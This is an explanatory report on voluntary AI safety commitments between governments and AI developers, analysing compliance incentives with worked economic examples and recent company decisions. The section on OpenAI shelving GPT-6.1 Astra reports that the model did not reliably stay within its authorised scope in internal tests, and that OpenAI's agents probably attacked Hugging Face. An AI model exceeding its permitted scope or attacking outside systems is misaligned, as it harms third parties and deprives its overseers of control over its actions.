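# When voluntary AI safety commitments between government and industry succeed

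## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and what counts as success

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to a government to do something the law does not require, such as letting outside experts test a new model. Companies that formally join a commitment are its signatories. A company can legally refuse to join, even under commercial or political pressure. Governments began to seek these promises in 2023, when almost no law dealt specifically with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In early 2026, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required.

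Governments used voluntary commitments in environmental policy long before they used them for AI. According to *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, an assessment by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), officials, firms and business associations invented these approaches in practice, whereas economic theory prescribed taxes and tradable permits. Systematic study of voluntary approaches came later. The AI commitments also grew out of meetings rather than theory. President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and by July seven companies had made promises to the administration, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

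### Four forms of commitment

The OECD assessment and *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a collection of research for policy-makers, use the same three categories: commitments that a firm makes alone, agreements that industry negotiates with public authorities, and schemes that a public agency designs and firms may join. The categories differ mainly in who writes the terms. AI policy needs one more category, for codes that help a firm show compliance with a law.

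The simplest form of voluntary commitment is a company's own pledge. In AI, an example is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do if they appear. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that several developers began to publish such policies in September 2023. The company writes the terms and can change them. Such a pledge is a promise to the public, and it becomes a commitment to a government only when a government takes it up. That happened in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks.

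In a negotiated agreement, officials and companies settle the terms together. The White House commitments of 2023 and the White House accord of September 2026 are examples. Most well-known agreements have one text for all signatories, but a government can also negotiate with companies one at a time. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the US Commerce Department, access to their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their arrangements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

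In a government programme, by contrast, officials write the terms and each company decides whether to take part. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design such a programme within 60 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly bars reading the programme as a compulsory licence.

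Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration finished the framework in early August but does not plan to publish it. A source told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the reported criteria for coverage. The programme is a borderline case under the definition above because the companies' participation is public, but outsiders cannot read what the companies agreed to and so cannot judge whether they are doing it.

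The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the AI example of a code tied to a law. Developers choose whether to sign, and signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign have the same duties but can show compliance in other ways.

### The main commitments since 2023

| Date | Commitment | Companies | What the companies promise |
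|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, with further rounds in September 2023 and July 2024 | White House voluntary AI commitments | 7, then 15, then 16 | Eight commitments on safety, security and trust |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (AI Seoul Summit) | 16, rising to 20 by February 2025 | To publish and follow a safety framework for severe risks |
| 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Open to developers of general-purpose models | Measures that help to show compliance with the AI Act |
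| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 6 | Internal controls, with internal, external and board-level checks on them |

The first seven companies to make the commitments at the White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. White House records show that eight more joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined in July 2024, when the White House called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

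The Seoul list was more international, with Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai from China. By February 2025, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, had also joined (MLex, 2025).

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. By December, the White House was listing SpaceX in place of xAI, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Five of the six had already signed both the White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. This overlap makes it harder to attribute a result to any one agreement. When OpenAI or Google tests whether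 a model is useful to hackers, it may be fulfilling all three agreements as well as following its own policy.

### What companies promised the White House in 2023

The full terms are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a short document with eight numbered commitments. Each company undertook to:

1. have its own staff and outside experts "red-team" its models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with particular attention to weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-copying and bias;
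2. work toward sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, which allow anyone who holds a copy to run it) against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. build watermarks or similar markers so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
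6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and its effects on fairness and bias;
7. give priority to research on the risks that AI poses to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An outsider can check whether a company has published a report, but nobody could say when a company had stopped giving "priority" to research on societal risks, because the White House set no amount or date for it.

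The scope was also narrower than the publicity suggested. In its fact sheet, the White House announced that the companies would test "their AI systems before their release". Under the full terms, the promises about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. These promises therefore excluded every model then on the market. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it means the date of release, a company whose new model is less powerful than a rival's has not committed to report on it.

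The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The White House commitments mostly list activities, while at Seoul the companies promised something closer to a decision rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, says the aim was for companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities and plan what they would do if a model crossed them.

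Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The companies also reaffirmed a list of existing good practices that follows the eight White House commitments almost item by item. The framework has to cover a sequence of steps:

- The company assesses the risks of a model across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
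- It sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
- It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights more closely.
- It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line.

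The last step leads to the strongest promise in any of the texts in the table, which is that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot reduce the model's risks below the company's thresholds.

Each company sets the thresholds that determine how much this promise constrains it. It takes advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but no one else has to approve the thresholds. The company also assesses whether a model has crossed them. A developer that set its thresholds very high could keep the promise for years without ever holding back a model. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they publish the change and their reasons. However, they accepted that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out the vaguest wording.

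Each company is also to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work, and to report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments. It may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but it should still share them with trusted actors such as its home government. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check its models and its adherence to the framework, so it can meet this term by explaining that outsiders have no role.

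The Seoul commitments are broader than the White House commitments in one respect. They cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so they also apply to a developer that has only caught up with the leaders.

### Three tests of success

People who call a commitment a success may mean that the signatories did what the text requires (compliance), that they did things they would not have done without the commitment (additionality), or that people are safer as a result (reduced harm). The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy: Effectiveness, Efficiency and Usage in Policy Mixes* (2003) examined the third sense for environmental schemes, asking whether voluntary approaches deliver the expected benefits at a reasonable cost.

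A developer can comply fully with a commitment that has no additionality and reduces no harm. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and already pays outside experts to test every one. It signs a commitment to have outsiders test each major release, and the following year outsiders again test all four. The developer has complied in full, but additionality is zero because it would have paid for the same four tests anyway. For the same reason, the commitment has reduced no harm, however useful the tests were.

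Now suppose the developer had paid for outside tests of only one model in four before signing. The commitment then accounts for three extra tests. But if the testers warn that a model helps novices break into computer networks, and the developer releases it unchanged, the public is no safer. The commitment therefore fails on harm, even though it passes on compliance and additionality.

A broken commitment may still count as a success. If a developer would have run one test without a commitment, but promises four and runs three, it has broken its promise and still run two more tests than it otherwise would have. Whether that is better than fully keeping a modest promise depends on what the extra tests lead to.

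The question of additionality came up as soon as the White House commitments appeared. A legal commentary, EDRM's *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI from OpenAI* (2023), noted that the companies said they were already taking steps towards safe and transparent AI, and concluded that the commitments "just confirm what they are already doing". The commentary based this opinion on the companies' wording and did not measure their conduct. Even if the opinion was accurate in July 2023, the commitments could still have an effect later, because a promise to continue an existing practice can matter when the practice becomes expensive or a competitor drops it.

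Each test needs different evidence. To judge compliance, an assessor needs the text of the commitment and a reliable account of what the company did. Additionality also requires an estimate of what the company would have done without the commitment, which nobody can observe directly. Reduced harm is the hardest to establish, especially for the severe risks the Seoul signatories had in mind. Catastrophes are rare, so several years without one would be unsurprising whether or not the commitment worked. Assessors therefore have to rely on intermediate results, such as whether testing found a dangerous capability and whether the company then fixed it or held the model back.

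Some sponsors have hoped for a less direct benefit. In September 2023 the White House described its commitments as a "bridge to government action", and the Carnegie Endowment sees the Seoul commitments as a baseline from which companies and governments might build a consensus. A text that signatories largely ignored could still reduce harm if lawmakers later turned its terms into a good law. Anyone who claims success on that ground has to show that lawmakers drew on the text and would not have written much the same law without it.

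## Deciding whether companies have reason to comply

Complying with a voluntary commitment costs a company money each time it pays outside testers or delays a release. No law makes it bear that cost, so anyone who designs or judges a commitment needs to know what other reasons the company has to comply. In *Voluntary agreements between government and business*, Bryden and colleagues (2013) looked for the conditions under which older agreements had worked.

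### What older agreements show

England's Department of Health sponsored the review to help plan an evaluation of its Public Health Responsibility Deal, a scheme launched in 2011 in which companies signed pledges on food, alcohol and exercise. The researchers searched eleven databases for English-language evaluations of agreements that had a transparent sign-up process and committed businesses to specific actions or results. They found 47 studies covering 36 agreements. Half concerned general environmental agreements, and more than half came from Europe.

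Agreements seemed most likely to work when they had significant penalties for non-compliance, credible monitoring with publicity, or both. The reviewers also recommended ambitious, clearly defined targets with a baseline and a deadline. They noted that some of the most effective agreements hardly looked voluntary, because companies lost so much money by staying out or missing the targets.

Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues (2012), in *Scoping Review of Evaluations of Voluntary Agreements Between Government and Business*, an earlier and longer report on the same work, described three schemes that put very different amounts of pressure on companies:

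- Under Australia's Greenhouse Challenge, launched in 1995, companies chose their own actions to cut emissions and could use a logo in their marketing. The scheme had independent verification but no sanctions. Most of the projects were cheap ones that quickly paid for themselves, or ones that the companies would have carried out anyway.
- In 1997 Belgium's battery industry agreed to collect and recycle batteries so as to avoid an environmental tax. If it missed its targets, it would have to pay a fine, and the tax would apply the following year. The industry always met or nearly met the targets.
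- From 2001 the United Kingdom offered companies an 80% rebate on a new energy tax if they took certain environmental actions. A company that failed would lose the rebate for at least two years. Every eligible sector joined, and 88% of the agreements' participants complied in the first period.

These cases fit the view that sanctions matter, but they don't isolate the effect of sanctions, since the schemes also differed in targets and industries. A high compliance rate is also poor evidence that an agreement changed what companies did. For example, companies in a British agreement on energy efficiency in the chemical industry were already working towards the target under another programme.

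The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Bryden and colleagues did not assess the studies' quality, many of the studies said little about their methods, and the review called its own conclusion about sanctions and monitoring tentative. It warned that researchers may have mainly evaluated agreements that did unusually well or badly, and that participants may exaggerate success to avoid regulation. It could not determine whether voluntary agreements work better than laws. For AI, the review's conditions are best used as a list of likely weak points to check in a draft commitment.

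### The case for and against a voluntary route

Governments often choose a voluntary agreement because they expect it to be quicker and cheaper than a law. Speed is an advantage in AI. The White House obtained its 2023 commitments about two months after it met the chief executives. Another advantage is that companies can change their tests as models change, without waiting for a legislature.

Officials can also learn from an agreement what to put in a later law. German authorities used one to reduce acrylamide, a possible carcinogen, in food while policy on it was still undeveloped. Officials may also gain access to company data and find out which targets are achievable. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the 2023 commitments, reported that several people valued the commitments because policymakers could see prototypes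 of possible rules in action.

The claim that voluntary agreements are cheaper has little support. Only nine of the studies in the 2013 review dealt with costs or benefits, and most of those could calculate only the costs. Companies also help write the terms and may steer them away from what matters most. A British agreement on tobacco advertising restricted posters, although advertising on shop fronts was more common. After tobacco companies in South Africa agreed to stop advertising on television, they greatly increased their radio advertising, which reached more people.

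AI companies have found similar gaps. OpenAI promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. According to Transformer, it met this promise with a scheme that excluded flaws in its models. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thinks the promise was worded so loosely that even a scheme with many such exclusions arguably complied.

Critics also argue that companies use voluntary programmes to prevent new laws. In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) accept that this happens, citing the climate programmes that George W. Bush's administration set up in place of mandatory rules. But they point out that campaign groups critical of industry also set up voluntary programmes, and that a programme created to prevent regulation can become more serious later. They would judge a programme by whether it changes what companies do.

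Voluntary commitments can pre-empt regulation. If lawmakers lose interest once companies have signed, the threat of regulation fades, and the companies lose one of their main reasons to comply. Belgium avoided this problem by deciding in advance which tax would follow a missed target, and when. The 2023 White House commitments set no date for the regulation that was to replace them.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and judged that developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design.

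### Where the incentive to comply comes from

#### Regulatory threat

A company may comply with a voluntary agreement to avoid a law that would cost it more. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator that offers a polluter an agreement while a law remains possible. If the law would cost the company $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing without an agreement, the company's expected loss is $30 million, so it should accept any agreement that costs less than that. At a 60% chance, it should accept one costing up to $60 million.

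In the model, the more likely a law is to pass, the more demanding the agreement. With a single company, the two sides can always find terms that suit both, partly because an agreement lets the company choose cheaper methods and saves on administration. A signed agreement is therefore not evidence that the law was likely to pass. Even if the law has a 5% chance of passing, the two sides can still agree, but only on terms that cost the company very little. With several companies, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

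#### Benefits reserved for members

Potoski and Prakash compare a voluntary programme to a club. The main burden of membership is meeting the club's standards, and in return only members can use its name to impress customers, investors and regulators. One member's use of the name doesn't reduce its value to another. Strict standards make the name worth more but deter some companies from joining. A larger membership makes the name better known, but if every company joins, membership no longer shows which ones are leaders.

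Nearly all the best-known American AI developers signed the 2023 commitments, so a customer choosing between OpenAI and Google learns nothing from their signatures. A government could reserve a more valuable benefit for companies that comply, such as lighter inspection. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to participants in its 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals. Even so, inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other companies, according to research that Potoski and Prakash cite.

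US law forbids many agencies from relaxing regulation as a reward for joining a voluntary programme. Nash found in *Government Clubs* that the government programmes with the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, which she linked to how agencies design them. A designer who adds a valuable reward should therefore check whether the entry conditions deter companies.

#### A reputation shared by the industry

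An accident at one company can damage its competitors. Chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme partly for this reason, and nuclear operators have a similar motive to review one another's plants. But a company benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it helps protect that reputation, which encourages free riding. Some trade associations respond by requiring their members to participate.

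Suppose a serious AI incident would cost six equally large developers $600 million in total, and one developer could reduce its probability by ten percentage points. That would save the industry $60 million on average, but the developer would save only $10 million. If that developer instead bore half of the total loss, it would save $30 million. This helps explain why large companies, which have more to lose from a damaged reputation, often take the lead in founding these programmes.

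### The decision as a rule

These incentives fit into one comparison. A company has a financial reason to comply if

*C* ≤ *B* + *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of complying and *B* is the private benefit, including the company's own share of any gain in reputation. *L* is what a penalty or new law would cost the company, and *p* is the extra probability of that penalty or law if the company does not comply. The word "extra" is important. If a law is certain to pass whatever the company does, the threat gives it no reason to comply, except perhaps to prepare.

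Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delay a model by three weeks so that outsiders can test it. The delay and the tests would cost $30 million. Customers who want independently tested models would bring in $10 million. A penalty would cost $100 million.

| Extra probability of a penalty | Private benefit plus expected penalty | Cost of complying | Reason to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $30 million | No |
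| 20% | $30 million | $30 million | Just enough |
| 30% | $40 million | $30 million | Yes |

The break-even probability is 20%, which is the cost minus the private benefit, divided by the penalty. A designer can lower it without raising the penalty. If a public body supplied the tests and cut the developer's cost to $20 million, a 10% chance of a penalty would be enough to make complying worthwhile.

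The threat of a law gives a company reason to keep a voluntary commitment only if the law would cost it more than the commitment does. A bill that would require only the tests the company has already promised, at the same cost, gives it little reason to keep that promise.

The rule also treats non-compliance as a calculated choice. Potoski and Prakash describe two other views: that professional norms can lead companies to keep their promises, and that some companies fail to comply because they lack the skill or information. Raising the penalty would do little for a company that doesn't know how to run the tests.

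### When competitors do not comply

A company's best choice often depends on what its rivals do. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show this with two identical factories. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100 in profit. If a factory cuts its emissions to *e* units, its profit falls to 100 − (10 − *e*)².

The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units instead of 20, and will tax both factories at $4 a unit if they miss the target. If both take part in a voluntary agreement, each cuts to 8 units. If only one takes part, it has to cut to 6. The table gives the profits of Factory 1 and then Factory 2, after any tax.

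| | Factory 2 takes part | Factory 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Factory 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If Factory 2 takes part, Factory 1 earns more by staying out. If Factory 2 stays out, Factory 1 is better off making the whole cut itself, because it keeps $84 instead of the $64 it would keep under the tax. So one factory complies and the other free-rides. The agreement meets the target but wastes money, because cutting four units at one factory costs more than cutting two at each.

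A tougher target makes the agreement more fragile. With a limit of 12 units, a factory that acts alone earns $36, the same as it would under the tax, so both factories may stay out of the agreement.

AI companies face a different problem, because one developer usually cannot make up for another's omission. If OpenAI fails to test its models as promised, Google cannot compensate by doing more tests on its own. If Congress would pass a law as soon as any one developer failed to comply, that threat would give a company a reason to comply only if it expected all the others to comply. A company that expected a rival to fail would pay for its own compliance and face the law anyway.

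Competition for customers also gives a company more to gain or lose from its decision. In the earlier example, complying costs the developer $30 million and brings it a private benefit of $10 million, while not complying carries a 30% chance of a $100 million penalty. Without competition, the developer has reason to comply. Now suppose it has a rival in the same position, and that if only one of them delays its model, $50 million of business moves to the other. The table gives the expected result for Company A and then Company B, in millions of dollars.

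| | Company B complies | Company B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Company A complies | −20, −20 | −70, +20 |
| Company A does not comply | +20, −70 | −30, −30 |

If B does not comply, A loses $80 million by complying and $30 million by not complying. If B does comply, A can win $50 million of business by not complying. A therefore does better by not complying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If neither complies, each loses $30 million, whereas each would have lost only $20 million if both had complied.

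The companies can solve this by each promising to comply as long as the other does. Suppose they face the same choice with every new model. A company that stops complying gains $40 million on the first model, because it makes $20 million instead of losing $20 million. Its rival then stops complying too, and the company is $10 million worse off on every later model. After four more models it has lost everything it gained, so a company that expects the contest to last longer than that has reason to keep complying.

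This works only if each company can soon see what the other has done and both prefer joint compliance to joint non-compliance. If the chance of a penalty fell to 10%, each would lose $20 million if both complied but only $10 million if both ignored the commitment, so neither would want the bargain. A third developer that had promised nothing could also take business from both.

The promise is weakest when a company believes that the next model could decide the race, because it then has little reason to care about later models. This problem is more serious for some AI developers than for most manufacturers because those developers expect their systems to speed up AI research itself.

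### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, published in 2023, said its safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

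Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In terms of the rule, Anthropic was saying that keeping the pledge now put it at a greater disadvantage and that no law would hold its rivals to the same terms.

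The policy replaces the old pledge with promises that depend on competitors. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
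- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when it could do so at similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise a delay.

The promise to match careful competitors resembles the conditional promise in the worked example, but it would be hard to trigger because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all the relevant competitors and admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. One careless rival would release Anthropic from the promise. In a close race with such a rival, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing, neither promise to delay applies. However, if Anthropic relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going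 ahead, the policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, to approve the risk report.

The change fits the rule, though the evidence for Anthropic's motives comes mostly from Anthropic. The company wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before competitors had forced the choice. A company that only wanted more freedom could have given the same explanation. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and objected that the old text could have stated such a condition if Anthropic had intended one.

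In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It already had that freedom, which gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to. The July edition, version 3.4, still included an appendix on competitors.

The change also shows how little protection the Seoul commitments gave. They require a company that revises its approach to publish the change and its reasons, and Anthropic did so. A signatory can therefore weaken the safety framework its Seoul promise depends on and still claim to comply.

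### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Seven months later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the decision followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Releasing the model would have been unusually risky for OpenAI. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that in July its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another attack, by a model that had already failed OpenAI's own tests, would have been very hard to defend to customers, courts or investigators. OpenAI faced this risk whether or not Congress passed a new law.

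OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting than Anthropic did under its old pledge. OpenAI had begun rolling out an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so it still had a new product to sell, and it could release the successor later. Anthropic's pledge could have stopped it from training more powerful models for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. A company may well accept a delay to one product but refuse an open-ended halt to its research.

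OpenAI's decision is consistent with its Seoul promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous by the company's own standards. But any company has commercial reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have made the same decision without the promise. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic cannot settle this, because outsiders don't know what either company expected to gain or lose. Without that information, the rule can be made to fit almost any decision afterwards. A stricter test would need estimates of the gains and losses written down before the company decided.

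### How credible is the threat of a federal law?

In early October 2026 the threat of a new US federal law on AI safety was weak. President Trump had kept his testing programme voluntary in June. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, he promised never to hold the industry back, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

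Some pressure for a law came from the industry itself. Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted binding national rules. Such rules can benefit companies. In the example of the two competing developers, a law that made both comply would leave each $10 million better off than if neither did. A company in that position has little to fear from such a law, so the prospect of one is a poor way to make it keep a promise.

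Companies can also influence the threat. In the model in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the probability of a law depends on a lobbying contest between polluters and environmental groups. Bryden and colleagues found that conflict within a government can make its threats less credible and strengthen the companies' bargaining position. Both points apply when a president publicly opposes the restrictions that his officials would need to threaten.

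Companies still face other penalties. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). State and EU laws impose further duties. A federal law could also quickly become more likely after a serious incident. Until that happens, officials who want companies to keep an expensive promise will need to offer them a larger private benefit or show each company that its rivals are keeping the same promise.

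## Choosing the signatories and writing terms that can be checked

Whoever designs a voluntary commitment has to decide which companies should sign it and what they should promise. The two decisions affect each other, because every extra test or week of delay the commitment requires gives some companies a reason not to sign.

### A small group or a large one

Suppose a government wants developers to pay for more outside tests of their models. If it asks each developer for six extra tests a year, five sign and the commitment produces 30 tests. If it asks for one, all twenty developers in the market sign and it produces 20. Whether the more demanding commitment is better depends largely on which five sign. If they build nearly all the most capable models, the other fifteen may matter little. But the five may simply be the most careful developers, in which case the commitment leaves out the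 models that most need testing. A designer would therefore do better to measure coverage by the share of the riskiest models included than by the number of signatories.

Lenient terms lead to what economists call adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people or companies that the party making it least wants. Suppose customers can't see how careful each developer is, but can see which ones belong to a government scheme. A careful developer already has a good reputation and gains little from joining a scheme that accepts everyone. A careless developer gains more, because membership makes it look as careful as the others. In the table, each developer joins if the benefit exceeds the cost.

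| Terms | Developer | Cost of joining | Benefit of joining | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Careful | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Lenient | Careless | $1 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Demanding | Careful | $2 million | $6 million | Yes |
| Demanding | Careless | $20 million | $12 million | No |

Under the demanding terms, a careful developer has to change little because it already does most of what the scheme requires. Membership is also worth more because the terms are too burdensome for careless developers.

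In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared environmental programmes run by four trade associations. They found that programmes without explicit penalties for rule-breaking tended to attract the more polluting companies.

Poor performers have the most room to improve, so it isn't always bad for them to join. It does harm when they can benefit from the scheme's good reputation without improving. A penalty such as expulsion helps prevent this, but only if someone checks what members do.

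Leaving a close competitor out of an AI agreement has an added drawback, because that competitor can take business from the signatories while they wait for test results. One compromise is two levels of membership. Every developer could sign a short list of basic terms, and those that also accepted the demanding terms would receive whatever benefit the government can offer. The basic level would still need terms that an outsider can check, or it would have the same weakness as any other lenient scheme.

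### What competition law allows

Rivals who agree on how they will behave can break competition law, even if they mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work, but the court rejected public safety as a reason for suppressing competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

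Competition law generally allows companies to agree on a minimum safety standard, especially if any company can take part and each remains free to do better. The carmakers' agreement, by contrast, discouraged each of them from exceeding the minimum. Exchanging prices or release plans is much riskier, and so is agreeing to hold products back, because that limits what customers can buy. A request from officials does not in itself exempt companies from the law.

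The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Both would do so only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. Neither company defined what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. To turn the idea into an agreement, companies would probably need to answer those questions and get explicit legal permission.

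The risk is lower if officials write the text and each company signs it separately and makes its own release decisions. An independent body can collect confidential evidence from each company and publish only whether it complied. Each signatory would learn whether its rivals were keeping their promises without learning their plans.

Companies can also limit what they share. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an information-sharing agreement that covers flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared information under the agreement but, as the Future of Life Institute points out, it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported.

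### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In England's Responsibility Deal, the government accepted almost any company and let industry take the lead on the terms. By March 2016 the deal had 776 partner organisations. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary who set it up, argued that partnership could secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". He also said businesses could reach people in ways the government could not.

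#### Who wrote the pledges

A plenary group chaired by the health secretary oversaw the deal. It had 21 members in September 2013, according to *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018), which summarises the findings of an independent evaluation. Sixteen represented major industries, two came from non-governmental organisations, two from government and one from a university. The plenary group had four networks below it, for food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. On the alcohol network, 11 of the 15 members came from large alcohol companies or their trade associations, and one of those 11 chaired it.

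The networks drafted the first pledges before the government invited charities and other civil society groups to join, although the Department of Health had to approve each pledge. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, withdrew from the alcohol network before the launch because they believed industry's interests were taking priority over public health. This left even fewer people in the network to argue for stronger terms.

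Each partner had to sign at least one collective pledge, submit a plan for delivering it and report on progress every year. Some pledges were quite precise. The table uses examples from Bekker, Mays and colleagues (2018), *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*.

| Network | What partners promised | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | By December 2013, over 80% of products on shelves would show alcohol units, official drinking guidelines and a warning about drinking in pregnancy | Yes. The pledge had a percentage, a date and a list of contents |
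| Food | From 1 September 2011, caterers would give calorie information for food and non-alcoholic drinks | Mostly. The pledge had a date and referred to agreed labelling principles |
| Health at work | Employers would include a section on staff health, with sickness absence rates, in annual reports or on websites | Yes, by reading the report or website |
| Physical activity | Organisations would use their "local presence" to get more people active, more often | No. The pledge had no number, starting point or date |

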